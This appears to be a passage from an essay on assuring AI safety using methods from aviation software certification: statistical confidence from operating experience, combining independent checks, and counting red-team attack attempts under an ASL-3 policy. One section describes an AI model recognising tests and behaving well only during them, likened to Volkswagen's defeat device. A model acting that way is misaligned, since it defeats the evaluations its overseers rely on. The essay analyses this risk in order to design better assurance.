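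### Building up confidence in use

Bloomfield and Rushby propose building up confidence in stages, which reduces the testing needed before release. They call this bootstrapping. Under ETOPS, airlines similarly used their experience of flying at 120 minutes to support approval for 180. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop, in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the repairs are imperfect and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

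Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, has criticised developers who rely only on testing and accumulated experience, because early users become test subjects if developers have no good reason to expect safety at the start. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts this approach if developers begin with justified confidence. Regulators therefore can't rely on gradual experience alone for a new technique, because indirect evidence has to provide the initial confidence.

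Experience also helps only if future use resembles past use. Software updates, changes in the environment and new attacks can all make it differ. An AI developer that replaces its model every four months would have to show how much of the old model's record applies to the new one. The FAA lets manufacturers count experience with another aeroplane towards the 250,000 engine-hours, but the aeroplane under review must provide a significant portion of the total. A similar rule for AI would let a developer count some of a predecessor's record but not rely on that record alone.

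Collecting enough observations may be easier for AI than it was for flight control software. A service with 50 million conversations a day would reach 3 billion in two months. If none of them gave serious help with a weapon, the 3/p rule would seem to show with 95% confidence that this happens less than once in a billion conversations.

But Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection of failures, and nobody can reliably judge every answer in 3 billion conversations. They also require future inputs to have exactly the same distribution as those in the record. Attackers look for inputs that ordinary users never tried, so a record of harmless use gives little reason for confidence about those inputs.

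Some harms are also too serious to learn from after they happen. Bloomfield and Rushby write that strategies based on recovering from failure do not directly apply where the risk is existential or irreversible. A company can recover from a chatbot giving bad refund advice, but correcting a chatbot after it has helped someone start a pandemic would not undo the harm.

### When a model behaves differently under test

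Ladkin and Littlewood explain why even a small difference in inputs matters. Some critical software has a maintenance mode that engineers enter with a special combination of inputs. The customer may not know about this mode, and the operating records may contain no examples of it. If the customer's new application occasionally produces that combination, the software switches modes and stops performing its normal function, even though the records show years without failure.

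An AI model that could distinguish a test from real use would break the condition much more thoroughly. Every test would contain the signal that makes the model behave well, so running more tests of the same kind would not help. Engineers programmed Volkswagen's cars to detect tests and behave differently during them, but developers worry that an AI model might learn to do this during training without anyone intending it.

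Combining different kinds of evidence is useful because they may miss different dangerous models. Suppose a behavioural test and an examination of the model's internal workings each miss 10% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of dangerous models pass both. If they always miss the same models, 10% still pass. Two behavioural tests would probably miss mostly the same models, since a model that recognises one test may well recognise the other.

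Examining the model's internal workings, its training records or its behaviour in real use would probably give more independent evidence. Assessors should still be cautious about multiplying the two checks' error rates, because the Knight and Leveson experiment shows that separate efforts can easily share mistakes. If a model has to pass both checks, they can safely say that the two together miss no more dangerous models than the better one misses alone.

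### What an AI developer could show

Suppose a developer wants to stop using classifiers to screen a model's conversations and instead train the model on data from which dangerous material has been removed. An ASL-3 policy that accepts "equivalent" assurance leaves open how to demonstrate equivalence. The developer could start from the result the level is meant to ensure, such as that attackers will rarely get seriously dangerous help, and give skilled testers the same time, tools and inference budget to attack each version of the system.

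If the testers make 300 separate attempts on the new version and none succeeds, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar attempts would succeed. That is useful evidence, but at a 1% success rate, someone who made 100 attempts would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show a rate below one in a million with the same confidence, the testers would need about 3 million failed attempts, too many for skilled testers to make by hand. Automated attacks could reach that number, but they would be good evidence only if they were as inventive as attacks by the people the level is meant to stop.

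An approval based on such a test should therefore specify the model, the attackers' resources and the kinds of attack tried, so that assessors know when to repeat the test. Assessors should also compare the old and new methods separately for each conclusion the level supports. For example, keeping dangerous material out of a model's training could protect better against theft than classifiers do, even if it was only as good against ordinary misuse. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the classifiers, but the model would still lack the dangerous material unless the thief could easily teach it.
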